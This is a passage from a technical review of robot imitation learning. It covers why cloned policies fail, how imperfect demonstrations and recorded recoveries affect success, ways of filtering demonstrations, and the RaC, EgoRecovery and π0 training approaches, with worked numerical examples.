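These experts were programs that responded correctly to every disturbance. The theorem's assumptions also exclude some common tasks in which a robot's motion changes abruptly, such as when a finger touches an object or a foot hits the ground. The paper suggests that its results should extend to systems that are smooth except at these abrupt changes, and acknowledges that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous robots.

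### Other reasons for a cloned policy to fail

A policy that fails on the road may have a different problem from the learner in the one-line example. In Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light case, the policy kept braking because it had learned to repeat its previous action. They trace such failures to limited data or to a model that can't represent the expert. In principle, with unlimited and varied data, a flexible enough model would learn when the previous action is misleading. With less data, it relies on whatever input predicts best in the recordings, and its errors concentrate in a few situations.

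Suppose a driver switches between the accelerator and the brake 20 times in 1,000 steps. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 98% of the time, but it's wrong at every switch. If it drove the car, it would never switch pedals. Adding demonstrations of recovery from the edge of the lane wouldn't necessarily help.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the easiest, the model can represent the expert, and they recommend collecting as much ordinary data as possible. In the hardest, the model can't represent the expert and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, so engineers have to query the expert in those states. The researchers expect the middle case to be common in practice. In this case, the model can't copy the expert everywhere, but the demonstrations include every relevant state at least occasionally. Engineers can then run the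 policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, and give more weight to the expert's existing examples from those states. This method, ALICE, needs no new demonstrations or labels.

Simchowitz and colleagues' result weakens the advice for the easiest case. Spencer and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the error on the expert's states can fall to zero. In the two-system construction, the model can represent the expert, but some error always remains with a finite number of demonstrations. If that error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and then grows by 5% at each step, extending the run from 100 to 200 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations to reach the same final error.

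A few checks can help distinguish these causes. A model that is too simple usually has a noticeable error even on its training examples, and a larger model reduces it. With too little data, the held-out error is clearly higher than the training error and falls as demonstrations are added. A policy that copies the last action can have a low average error, but engineers can detect the copying by measuring held-out error only at the steps where the expert changes action. They can also replace the previous-action input with the expert's choice at a moment when the running policy goes wrong, without changing the camera image. If the policy then acts correctly, that input is at fault. Retraining without the input is a cruder test, because a policy may need its past actions to move smoothly.

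To detect missing recoveries, engineers have to start the policy slightly off the expert's path, as in the ChauffeurNet tests, and give it correct values for its other inputs, such as the previous action. They can then compare its response with the expert's. In the one-line example, a deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.0011 after one step under the cloned policy and 0.0005 under the expert.

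## Mixed-quality demonstrations that help in some tests and hurt in others

DART and similar methods use software to push a competent expert off course, while less skilled people go off course on their own. If they still finish the task, their recordings show how to recover, so a few clumsy demonstrations might make a cloned policy more robust. But the recordings also contain their mistakes, and plain cloning copies those too.

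### Six operators of graded skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded people remotely operating simulated robot arms and published the data as a benchmark called robomimic. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. For a second set, six operators each gave 50 demonstrations per task, for a total of 300. Mandlekar and colleagues graded two of these operators as better, two as okay and two as worse. The less skilled operators took longer to finish, and the paper associates low skill with mistakes such as missed grasps.

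Cloning easily handled the simplest task, lifting a cube, with either set. Two harder tasks are more informative. In Can, the arm moves a drink can from a large bin to a small one. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of cloned policies that see only the current state and of recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier steps.

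| Training data | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 worse, 100 okay | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| 100 worse, 100 better | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 okay, 100 better | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All 300 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
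| 200 from the proficient operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding the worse operators' 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100 made the policy without memory worse on both tasks, and its result on Square fell from 58.7% to 46.7%. The same addition improved the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3% on Square, and training on all 300 demonstrations raised it to 78.0%.

Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act on the current observation alone. Two operators may do different things in the same state, and a policy without memory can't determine which operator's motion it is partway through. A policy with memory may be able to infer this from the last few steps and continue that motion instead of mixing the two. It also benefited from being able to represent several alternative actions. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action, its success rate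 on a two-armed task called Transport fell by a relative 58%.

The gain on Square doesn't show that the policy learned to recover, because the extra demonstrations may have helped simply by adding more data, and the tests didn't start the arm in off-course states. It made little difference whether the extra hundred came from the worse operators (73.3%) or the okay ones (74.0%). An equal number of demonstrations from the proficient operator gave 84.0%, so good data were still the better choice when available. Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure is an average over three training runs, using only the best version of the policy from each.

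### Rewards that separate good actions from bad

Suppose a dataset contains ten visits to the edge of a road. In four, the driver steers back and finishes the trip, and in the other six, the driver goes straight and crashes. A cloned policy that matches these frequencies will steer back 40% of the time. A method that also receives a reward, 1 for finishing and 0 for crashing, can learn that steering back leads to the higher reward and always do it.

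Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings that include rewards, without running the policy, and estimates how much reward will follow each action. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that it can do better with noisy data than cloning does with the same amount of expert data.

Their analysis uses a number C*, the largest ratio of how often an ideal policy takes an action in a state to how often that pair appears in the data. Perfect demonstrations have a C* of 1. Let S be the number of states, N the number of recorded steps and T the horizon, and suppose a run can earn at most 1 in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on how far each method falls short of the ideal policy are

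cloning: (C* − 1) × T + S × T / N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C* × S × T / N) + C* × S × T / N

If C* is 1, the first cloning term disappears and cloning has the better bound. Kumar and colleagues also prove that no offline method can improve on S × T / N in the worst case when the demonstrations are perfect. But if C* is above 1, more data won't remove the first cloning term, while both terms of the other bound shrink towards zero as N grows. An operator who makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, and otherwise visits the same states as the ideal policy, has a C* of about 1.001. With T = 100, the first cloning term is then about 0.1, which matches the roughly one run in ten that contains a mistake for the policy to copy.

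Noise helps only if it puts the right states and actions into the data. Kumar and colleagues' coverage condition requires that, for some number b, every state-action pair that makes up at least b/T of the ideal policy's steps also makes up at least b of the data. With T = 100 and b = 0.01, a pair that occurs once in 10,000 of the ideal policy's steps has to make up at least 1% of the data. A noisy expert may record such a pair often, while a careful one may almost never record it. Under this condition, and with a suitable b, the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with √T, while the bound for cloning on expert data grows with T. These results treat every state separately, so they don't account for how neural networks generalize between similar states.

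Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm that opens a drawer and picks up the object inside. In two versions of the task, the arm first has to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. A script provided 5,000 expert runs for each version, all successful. A noisy version of the script provided another 5,000, succeeding only 40 to 50% of the time with the drawers and 70% of the time at grasping. The offline method was CQL (conservative Q-learning), which assigns low values to actions that the data don't support. Success rates in percent were:

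| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an object first | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Replacing cloning with CQL on the expert data added 9 to 32 points. Training CQL on the noisy data instead added another 41 to 62, so most of the gain came from the noise. The comparison doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, but the failed runs in that data would have given a cloned policy many wrong actions to copy.

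The advantage was less consistent in seven Atari games, where half of the noisy data was mostly random play from early in a program's training. CQL trained on this mixture beat cloning on expert data in five games and lost in Pong and Q*bert.

Kumar and colleagues expect learning from rewards to help most when a run has only a few critical states, in which nearly every action is wrong. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths but has to aim carefully at a narrow doorway. Cloning copies the demonstrator's path everywhere, while a method that uses rewards can quickly settle on any of the good actions in the open area. Along a cliff edge, every state is critical, so this advantage disappears.

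The six crashes are useful here because they show what happens when a driver goes straight on at the edge, which the four good recoveries alone would not show. A policy cloned from only the four recoveries would also steer back, but a person would first have to pick out the right responses. The reward makes that selection unnecessary.

This may not work as well with human recordings. In robomimic, after training on demonstrations from all six operators, CQL succeeded in 22.0% of attempts at Can and 0.7% at Square, while cloning without memory succeeded in 86.0% and 52.7%. Mandlekar and colleagues also built a simpler test for Can, in which one operator gave two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one that tossed the can out of the bin. Even with this clear difference in outcomes, CQL succeeded in only 6.0% of attempts, compared with 64.0% for cloning. IRIS,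 which combines learned values with a memory of earlier steps, succeeded in 75.3%.

Poor tuning may explain some of the mixed results. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, often did no better than cloning until they tuned it with a procedure that doesn't require running the policy. After tuning, it did about as well as cloning on expert recordings of people controlling a simulated hand. But they didn't test it on noisy human recordings, and their strongest results come from data with software-generated noise. A person's mistakes tend to be less random and may depend on things that the recorded state doesn't include.

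### The same states with right and wrong labels

Without a reward, the effect of varied data depends on whether the recorded actions are still correct. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) separated the effect of varied states from the effect of incorrect actions. They wrote scripts that solve two simulated tasks and added random noise in two ways. Motion noise disturbed the movement after the script had chosen its command, so the recorded command was still correct, as in DART. Command noise changed the command itself, and they recorded the changed command as the expert's action. Noise of matching size leads to the same states either way, so only the recorded actions differ.

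In a simple task where a point has to move around an obstacle, policies trained on ten demonstrations with motion noise succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 78% to 89% for command noise. For the other task, a version of Square, the table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three datasets, when the test had only slight motion noise.

| Noise level (motion / command) | Motion noise, 50 demonstrations | Command noise, 50 demonstrations | Motion noise, 200 demonstrations | Command noise, 200 demonstrations |
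|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.005 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 69.0 |
| 0.1 / 0.01 | 42.3 | 61.3 | 69.7 | 80.7 |
| 0.2 / 0.02 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.3 / – | 57.3 | – | 47.0 | – |
| 0.4 / – | 30.0 | – | 31.3 | – |

Belkhale and colleagues match a motion noise of 0.2 with a command noise of 0.02. At these levels, policies trained on correct labels did better, and the gap was wider with 50 demonstrations than with 200. They explain that the command errors average to zero, so a policy can recover the right command from many examples but not from a few.

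The results at lower noise levels fit this account less well. If the same factor of ten applies there, the medium command noise did better than its counterpart with both 50 and 200 demonstrations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that wrong labels hurt when noise is strong and data are scarce, but not that they always hurt. Real slips are also more harmful than this noise, because a person who tends to let the wheel drift to the right makes errors that don't average to zero.

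Even correctly labeled variety has a limit. Too much motion noise lowered success on Square because the examples became spread too thinly. Belkhale and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose the learner matches the expert's action in a state, noise with standard deviation σ then disturbs each of d coordinates, and the data contain n examples of what happens next. The chance that the learner's next state is within a distance e of a recorded one, in every coordinate, is roughly

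1 − (1 − erf(e / 2σ)ᵈ)ⁿ

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. With three coordinates, ten examples and σ equal to e, this is 78%. Doubling the noise lowers it to 19%, and it then takes about 100 examples to bring it back up to 88%. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats the distances to different recorded states as independent, but it shows why the useful amount of variety depends on the size of the dataset.

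Belkhale and colleagues also looked for measures that would predict which robomimic recordings make good policies. The variety of states did not predict success. Less consistent actions, measured by comparing actions in nearby states, were often associated with lower success, but not always. On Square, for example, the worse operators grasped different parts of the nut and policies trained on their data almost never succeeded, yet their actions were about as consistent as the better operators'. Longer demonstrations were associated with lower success on both tasks. The better operators took 190 steps on average to complete Square, and the worse ones took 350.

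### Ten slips in a hundred drives

Filtering out longer demonstrations can remove recoveries, because a recovery takes time. Suppose a driver records 100 lane-keeping drives, each with 100 steps in the lane. In ten of them, she lets the wheel go slack once, crosses the line and needs two extra steps to get back.

An engineer who keeps the fastest 50 drives loses all ten recoveries. Keeping everything means training on ten slips in 10,000 in-lane steps, so a policy that matches these frequencies leaves the lane by copying a slip once in 1,000 steps, in addition to its own errors. A third option is to keep all the drives but leave the slip actions out of the loss:

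loss = ∑ₜ wₜ × ℓ(π(xₜ), aₜ)

where π(xₜ) is the policy's action in state xₜ, aₜ is the driver's, and ℓ measures the mismatch. The weight wₜ is 0 for a slip and 1 for every other action. The steps after the slip stay in the training data, including the view from over the line and the steering that brings the car back.

In the two-state model of the car, assume that a policy trained on the recoveries returns to the lane with probability 0.5 at each step. The table gives the expected number of steps off the lane in a 100-step run. The columns differ in how often the policy leaves the lane through its own errors and in whether it could return without training on recoveries.

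| Training data | Own error 1 in 100, can't return unaided | Own error 1 in 10,000, can't return unaided | Own error 1 in 10,000, can return anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 50 | 37.2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| All 100 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| All 100, slips left out of the loss | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first policy benefits greatly from the recoveries and is barely affected by the slips, because ten copied slips add little to its own errors. The second policy rarely errs, so copied slips cause most of its departures, and leaving them out of the loss cuts its time outside the lane by a factor of eleven. The third policy can already return to the lane. Keeping all the data makes its performance eleven times worse, while the speed filter does no harm.

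Over a long run, the share of time off the lane is l/(l + r), where l is the chance of leaving and r is the chance of returning. So adding imperfect demonstrations to plain cloning reduces this share if it multiplies r by more than it multiplies l. In the first column, the slips raise l by 10% while r rises from zero. In the third column, r doesn't change and l becomes eleven times larger.

The example makes the speed filter look better than it is, since it leaves out the harm from halving the data. It also makes the third option look easier than it is, because someone has to identify the slips. A driver's attention may lapse well before the car crosses the line, and a missed grasp may begin with a slightly wrong approach. If an engineer marks only the moment when the gripper closes on nothing, the policy still learns that approach. Some developers instead keep every action and give the policy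 a quality label for each recording as an input.

### Demonstrations that policies do better without

Demo-SCORE, a filter by Chen and colleagues, is one of several recent methods that choose demonstrations automatically. It trains a classifier on the policy's own runs to estimate, for each state, how likely the run is to succeed, then discards any demonstration whose average estimate is below a threshold. Every demonstration in the original set completed the task, so the filter is meant to remove strategies that worked for the person but don't work reliably for the robot, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, where it slips easily.

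Filtering this way raised success in their tests, but it might also remove recoveries. A policy that can't recover usually fails once it goes off course, so the classifier learns to give off-course states a low score. If it scores on-course states 0.8 and off-course states 0.2, a demonstration with 100 steps on course and 25 spent recovering averages 0.68. A threshold of 0.7 would discard that demonstration, removing an example of recovery because the policy had seen too few of them. Chen and colleagues note that varied demonstrations may still be useful for pretraining, before the final stage of imitation.

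*CUPID* assigns credit more directly, by estimating how much each demonstration influenced the policy's actions in test runs. It counts that influence as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed. In principle, a demonstrated recovery earns credit when the policy uses it and succeeds, but it may lose credit if the policy copies only part of it and then fails.

The paper tested CUPID on the robomimic data from the six operators, using a diffusion policy and 100 test runs to estimate the influences. Filtering had very different effects on three of the tasks:

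- On Transport, in which two arms hand over a hammer, a version that also scored the consistency of demonstrations kept fewer than a third of the 300. The resulting policy did better than a published one ten times its size.
- On Square, removing almost any demonstrations lowered success.
- On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result, so most of the demonstrations were redundant.

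The Square result fits Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that a policy with memory did better on that task when trained on data from all six operators than on any subset they tried. The paper suggests that filtering helps most on tasks that need precision, and that policies can tolerate or even benefit from poor demonstrations on others. But Square also needs precision, so this can't be the whole explanation.

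*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) introduces a third method, DemInf, which scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states and actions, without running a policy. Mutual information is high when the actions in a dataset are varied overall but predictable from the state. In CUPID's tests on robomimic, DemInf was the best at keeping the demonstrations that people had graded highly, but policies trained on its selections did no better than those trained on CUPID's, and sometimes did worse. The version of CUPID that also scored consistency beat a filter with access to the human grades in three of five comparisons.

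Filters based on consistency did badly when the robot faced an unexpected change. In one experiment, a real arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID used those failures to remove sliding demonstrations and raised success to between 84% and 88%. DemInf, a consistency-based filter, rated the pick-up demonstrations as low quality because they varied more, and policies trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

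Picking up the bin is a different strategy rather than a recovery, but the same mistake can happen with recoveries. They are rare, slow and unlike the usual motion, so a filter that rewards predictable actions may treat them as noise. In its main results, *CUPID* groups the selected demonstrations by operator skill, strategy and background color, but not by whether the operator went off course and came back. Higher success after filtering could therefore mean that the filter kept the useful recoveries, or that the policy went off course less often and so needed them less. To find out which, researchers would have to count the recoveries in the data before and after filtering, then start the policies trained on each dataset from the same off-course states.

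## Hanging a shirt with recorded recoveries and retries

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted recoveries and corrections in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used dataset of robot manipulation. Only 3.68% of the recordings contained a recovery, while 16.58% contained a correction.

They define "recovery" and "correction" narrowly. Suppose a robot is pushing a hanger into the collar of a shirt and the tip catches on the fabric. Pulling the hanger back out is a recovery, because it ends in a state that demonstrations pass through earlier in the task. Working the tip free and on into the collar is a correction, because it ends in a state from later in the task. The difference hardly matters for keeping a car in its lane, since a car that steers back is also moving forward. But pulling the hanger out undoes some of the robot's progress, so a skilled operator who wants to finish the task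 has little reason to do it.

RaC, short for recovery and correction, is a method for deliberately collecting both. Hu and colleagues tried it on three real tasks for a pair of robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeout box. They also tried it on a simulated assembly task.

### Backing up before trying again

Operators first record complete demonstrations, and a policy learns from them by ordinary cloning. The policy then runs the robot while an operator watches, holding virtual-reality controllers. When a failure looks imminent, the operator presses a button and takes over, following two rules:

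1. Move the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current subtask.
2. End the run there, even if later subtasks remain.

Software colors the camera view by where the grippers spent their time in the first demonstrations, so operators can see which states are familiar. After each round of takeovers, the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far.

The second rule exists because an operator's help can leave the policy starting the next subtask from a position it might not have reached by itself, such as with the hanger neatly in the collar. Hu and colleagues expected data from such positions to be of little use, and preferred to spend the operators' time on the earlier subtasks.

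The training data consists of the complete demonstrations, the operators' takeovers and the runs that the policy finished without help. As in HG-DAgger, the policy's own steps are excluded from runs with a takeover, including the failed insertion that made the operator step in. Unassisted successes are kept whole, so they can include mistakes that the policy corrected itself, such as missing the collar and backing out before succeeding.

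### Why going back can be easier than going forward

A shirt can be ready for the hanger in many positions on the table, but the hanger is correctly inside it in only a few. Backing out therefore takes less precision than inserting, and Hu and colleagues argue that a policy can learn it from fewer examples. Once the robot is back in a familiar state, the policy also has plenty of data on what to do next. In HG-DAgger, operators take over without these rules and mostly show the policy how to continue the task from an unfamiliar state, which it has to learn as a new skill.

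A policy that can back out of a failed insertion can try again. Suppose it inserts the hanger correctly in 60% of attempts and can always return to the starting position after a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.4ᵏ, which is 84% for two attempts and 93.6% for three.

The effect is larger over a whole task. Hanging a shirt takes five subtasks, and all of them have to succeed. If each attempt at a subtask had a 60% chance of success, 7.8% of runs would succeed with one attempt per subtask, 42% with up to two, and 72% with up to three.

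These results all depend on the attempts being independent. The table shows the percent chance of completing one subtask under other assumptions that give the same 60% chance of success on the first attempt.

| Assumption | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, always backs out | 60 | 84 | 93.6 |
| Independent attempts, backs out 90% of the time | 60 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
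| Half the shirts are easy (90% per attempt), half hard (30%) | 60 | 75 | 82.8 |
| Always fails on 40% of shirts | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the third row, attempts on any one shirt are still independent, but a failure is evidence that the shirt is hard to hang. In the last row, retrying wastes time.

### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The last row can describe a real policy. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a failed attempt changes nothing the policy observes, a policy that always responds the same way to the same input will choose the same strategy again. When its first choice is right with probability ρ at each of N subtasks, it completes the whole task with probability at most ρᴺ. With ρ = 0.6 and five subtasks, this limit is again 7.8%, however often the policy retries.

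The RaC policy's second attempt will differ from its first, because the policy generates its motions from random noise and a failed insertion usually moves the shirt or the hanger a little. But the policy receives only the current camera images and robot state, so it has no record of what it has tried and can't rule out an approach that has already failed.

*MEM* (2026) gives a robot policy such a record of recent camera images. In one test, the robot had to pick up chopsticks from a table at an unfamiliar height, and it often closed its gripper in the wrong place. After a failure, a person took over and demonstrated a better grasp height. During training, the failed attempt stayed in the policy's memory while the policy learned the correction that followed. In another test, the robot had to open a fridge without knowing which way the door swung. The demonstrators didn't know either, so their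 recordings contained real failed attempts.

The policy with memory learned to change its approach after a failure, while one without memory gained much less from the same corrections. Plain cloning has no use for mistakes, but here a failed grasp shows which height to avoid, so it is worth keeping as an input even though the policy shouldn't copy it.

Direct measurements of independence between attempts are rare. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran a low-cost arm for 51 minutes with two policies, one that put a cube into a tray and one that took it out. Right after a failed placement, the next placement succeeded in 8 of 13 cases, compared with 28 of 47 overall. This is consistent with independence, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate dependence. The arm also returned to a fixed position between attempts, which probably made them more independent.

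In an earlier session with the same arm, the policy for taking the cube out failed twice in a row, each time with the arm hovering one or two centimeters above the cube. Telrandhe and Sharma later retrained this policy with 25 extra demonstrations that started from failures. It succeeded in 3 of 6 attempts before retraining and 30 of 32 afterwards, but this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### Five hours of data against 89

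With about five hours of human data, the final shirt-hanging policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. The trials covered five shirts, each in three orientations and with four hanger positions on the rack. An uncut video on the *RaC* project page shows 48 successes in 60 trials (80%), one more success than the paper's figure implies.

Hu and colleagues compare this with ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier project whose policy hung shirts with 75% success. They closely copied its easier setup, using the same kinds of child-size polo shirts, hanger and rack. ALOHA Unleashed had 5,345 demonstrations of the easier task, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours, assuming one minute each. They base their claim of a tenfold saving in data on this estimate.

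The size of the saving is uncertain. The two projects used different robots and networks, and the earlier policy had also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which aren't included in the 89 hours. The five hours for RaC exclude runs that the policy finished by itself, although these went into the training data, so the operators presumably worked with the robot for longer than that. The result does show similar success from far fewer demonstrations, but with 60 trials, the 95% interval around 78.3% extends from about 66% to 87%, so it doesn't show that RaC was more reliable than the earlier policy.

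A second comparison, with the model GR-3, is weaker. Its developers trained it on 116 hours of shirt-hanging demonstrations but reported average progress through the task instead of full successes. Hu and colleagues measured their figure of about 63.6% from the bar heights in a GR-3 diagram. The GR-3 robot also had to turn its base towards the rack before hanging the shirt.

The comparisons within the study are better evidence because the robot and the type of network stay the same. On the shirt task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting additional complete demonstrations. Hu and colleagues made this comparison on only one of the real tasks because large sets of demonstrations are expensive to collect. RaC also did consistently better than HG-DAgger, which did better than collecting additional demonstrations.

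### Testing the two rules

HG-DAgger lacks both of RaC's rules, so the comparison can't show how much each rule contributes. Hu and colleagues studied the rules separately on the simulated assembly task, where the robot fits blocks and sockets together.

Under the first rule, operators recorded one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without it, they recorded about three at first and as many as ten in later rounds. So operators who follow their own judgment mostly continue the task, which is consistent with the DROID count.

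To test the second rule, Hu and colleagues dropped the first and compared runs that ended after a takeover with runs that continued. Performance improved faster with data when the runs ended. They suspect that continuing produces states shaped by both the human and the policy, which the policy won't reach on its own. They didn't repeat this test on the real robots, where the rule adds work because someone has to reset the scene after every takeover.

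*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a different approach, in which control can pass back and forth between the policy and a human several times in one run, without a restart after each failure. This gives the policy more early practice on the later parts of a long task. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show which choice is better.

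A recorded recovery may also include parts the policy shouldn't copy, such as the operator hesitating or taking a detour before reaching a familiar state. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) therefore separates collecting a recovery from selecting what to imitate, so the system may save the whole path but have the policy imitate only some of it.

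### Do more recoveries cause more success?

Hu and colleagues also compared each policy's success rate with its average number of recoveries per successful test run. Both rose from one training round to the next, and the relationship between them was roughly linear. The researchers compare this to language models that solve more problems when they write longer chains of reasoning, and describe it as test-time scaling.

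This is a correlation between policies that differ in other ways. A later policy has trained on more data of every kind, so it should also be better at inserting the hanger on the first attempt. The average also includes only successful runs, so it misses cases where a weak policy backs out correctly but still fails. A more direct test would be to stop one finished policy's runs after the first, second or third attempt at a subtask. If retries matter as much as Hu and colleagues believe, the success rate should drop sharply when the policy gets only one attempt.

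Retries also take time. In the simulated task, successful RaC runs were longer than those of the other methods. Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *χ0*, with robots that flatten, fold and hang clothes. Corrections collected with DAgger were critical for a high success rate, but they also led to more retrying. A robot that needs three attempts to hang each shirt may be too slow to be useful, even if its success rate is perfect.

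### Failures set up by hand

Deliberately putting the robot into a failed position would be quicker than waiting for the policy to fail. Hu and colleagues decided against this because they expected staged failures to differ from the policy's real ones. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) staged failures and had people demonstrate many of the recoveries with their own hands, filmed from their own viewpoint. Operators recorded about 516 of these hand demonstrations per hour, compared with 49 recoveries per hour when they controlled the robot.

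Because a human hand moves differently from a gripper, the method extracts from the hand's motion only how large the correction is and how it unfolds over time. It gets the direction of the correction and the contact with the object from the robot's own recordings. A separate part of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover.

Ge and colleagues tested policies on four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. All the policies trained on 50 ordinary robot demonstrations. Each policy made 80 attempts from normal starting positions and 80 from failed ones. The table gives success rates in percent.

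| Added training data | Normal start | Failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 0 |
| 300 hand recoveries | 42.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 ordinary hand demonstrations | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 hand recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| The same data with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0 | 85.0 |

The first row clearly shows missing recovery behavior. The policy completed more than a third of its attempts from normal starts but failed all 80 that started from a failure. Adding 300 ordinary hand demonstrations to its training data raised success from normal starts to 45% but left success from failures at zero.

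Hand recoveries alone helped little, probably because the policy had no examples of corrections made with a gripper. They helped much more when combined with the 50 robot recoveries. Using the time to record more robot recoveries instead was less effective, and success from failed starts reached only 60% with 80 of them.

The results don't fully resolve the concern about staged failures, because the failed starts in the tests came from the same family as those in the training data. They don't show whether a policy would recover from a different kind of failure. Success from normal starts did rise from 37.5% to 56.3% with the robot recoveries, and in those runs the policy had to deal with its own errors. But the recoveries also doubled the number of robot recordings, so some of this gain may come from having more data.

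### Errors that cannot be undone

Backing up only works if the robot can return to an earlier state, which it can do by pulling a hanger back out of a collar but not after tearing the shirt. Suppose, as before, that each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and that one failure in five ruins the task. Each attempt then has an 8% chance of ruining the task and a 32% chance of leading to another attempt. Even with unlimited retries, the subtask succeeds only 60/68 of the time, or about 88%. The chance of completing five such subtasks is about 53%, compared with 100% if every failure were harmless.

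Failures of this sort can be minor. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm sometimes knocked the cube out of its own reach, and a person had to bring it back. In sessions where the robot also called for help after two failures in a row, the person spent 10.4 seconds helping per success. Retrieving out-of-reach cubes took 7.1 of those seconds, and responding to calls after repeated failures took less than one second. Dai and colleagues point out that when two arms hold an object, a small deviation can make the object drift irreversibly.

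Hu and colleagues end a test run when the robot reaches a state it can't recover from, so their success rates already reflect these failures. Their operators also take over before a failure is complete. This timing matters most when the damage would be irreversible. An operator can't record a recovery once a glass has hit the floor, but one who takes over while it is slipping can show the policy how to put it down safely.

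## Robot foundation models trained on rough data first and curated data last

RaC's operators recorded recoveries deliberately, one task at a time. A robot foundation model is a single large network trained on many tasks and robots, which developers usually adapt to a particular task with further training. The thousands of hours of recordings used to train it come from many operators and are likely to contain some recoveries even if nobody asked for them. They also contain mistakes. The company Physical Intelligence initially dealt with these by training on rough data first and good data last. Its later models receive labels that separate good actions from bad ones.

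### The π0 recipe

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) described the company's first model in *π0*. The model adds a part that outputs chunks of 50 robot actions to a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. In the first stage, pretraining, it learned from over 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, covering 68 tasks and seven robot setups. Public datasets made up 9.1% of the training mixture. To keep the largest tasks from dominating, the team weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples, so a combination with 100 times as much data gets only about seven times the weight.

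In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model trained on curated demonstrations of a single task, with about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. These demonstrations were meant to show a consistent and fluent strategy.

Black and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a result, that a model trained only on good demonstrations doesn't learn to recover, because they rarely contain mistakes, and that one trained only on rough data doesn't learn to work efficiently. They expect a model trained on both to imitate the good demonstrations when it can and fall back on "a repertoire of recoveries and corrections" when it can't.

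The order of training could have this effect because curated demonstrations mostly cover ordinary states, where fine-tuning can replace the slips that the model copied earlier. They contain few off-course states, so they do little to directly change the recoveries it learned for those states. But fine-tuning may still weaken the recoveries, because the same parameters produce the actions in both kinds of state.

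In the two-state model of the car, suppose the pretrained policy leaves the lane with probability 0.02 per step and returns with probability 0.5. It spends an average of 3.8 of 100 steps off the lane. If fine-tuning halves the chance of leaving and doesn't change the chance of returning, the average falls to 1.9. If fine-tuning halves the chance of leaving but also reduces the chance of returning to 0.1, the average rises to 8.4, which is worse than before fine-tuning.

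### What the π0 experiments compared

Black and colleagues tested the recipe on seven difficult tasks, including folding laundry, clearing a table and packing eggs. They compared the full recipe with pretraining alone and with training on only the curated data. They ran 10 trials per task and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The full recipe generally did best and earned more than half the maximum score on every task. Pretraining helped most on the hardest tasks.

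These results support pretraining, but they don't show that the rough parts of the data taught the robots to recover. The model without pretraining was trained on none of the 10,000 hours of data, so it had also seen fewer objects and successful grasps. The same amount of flawless data might have helped as much. In addition, the scores measure how much of a task the robot completed, so a robot that never slips can score the same as one that slips and recovers. Black and colleagues say they don't yet know which kinds of pretraining data help most.

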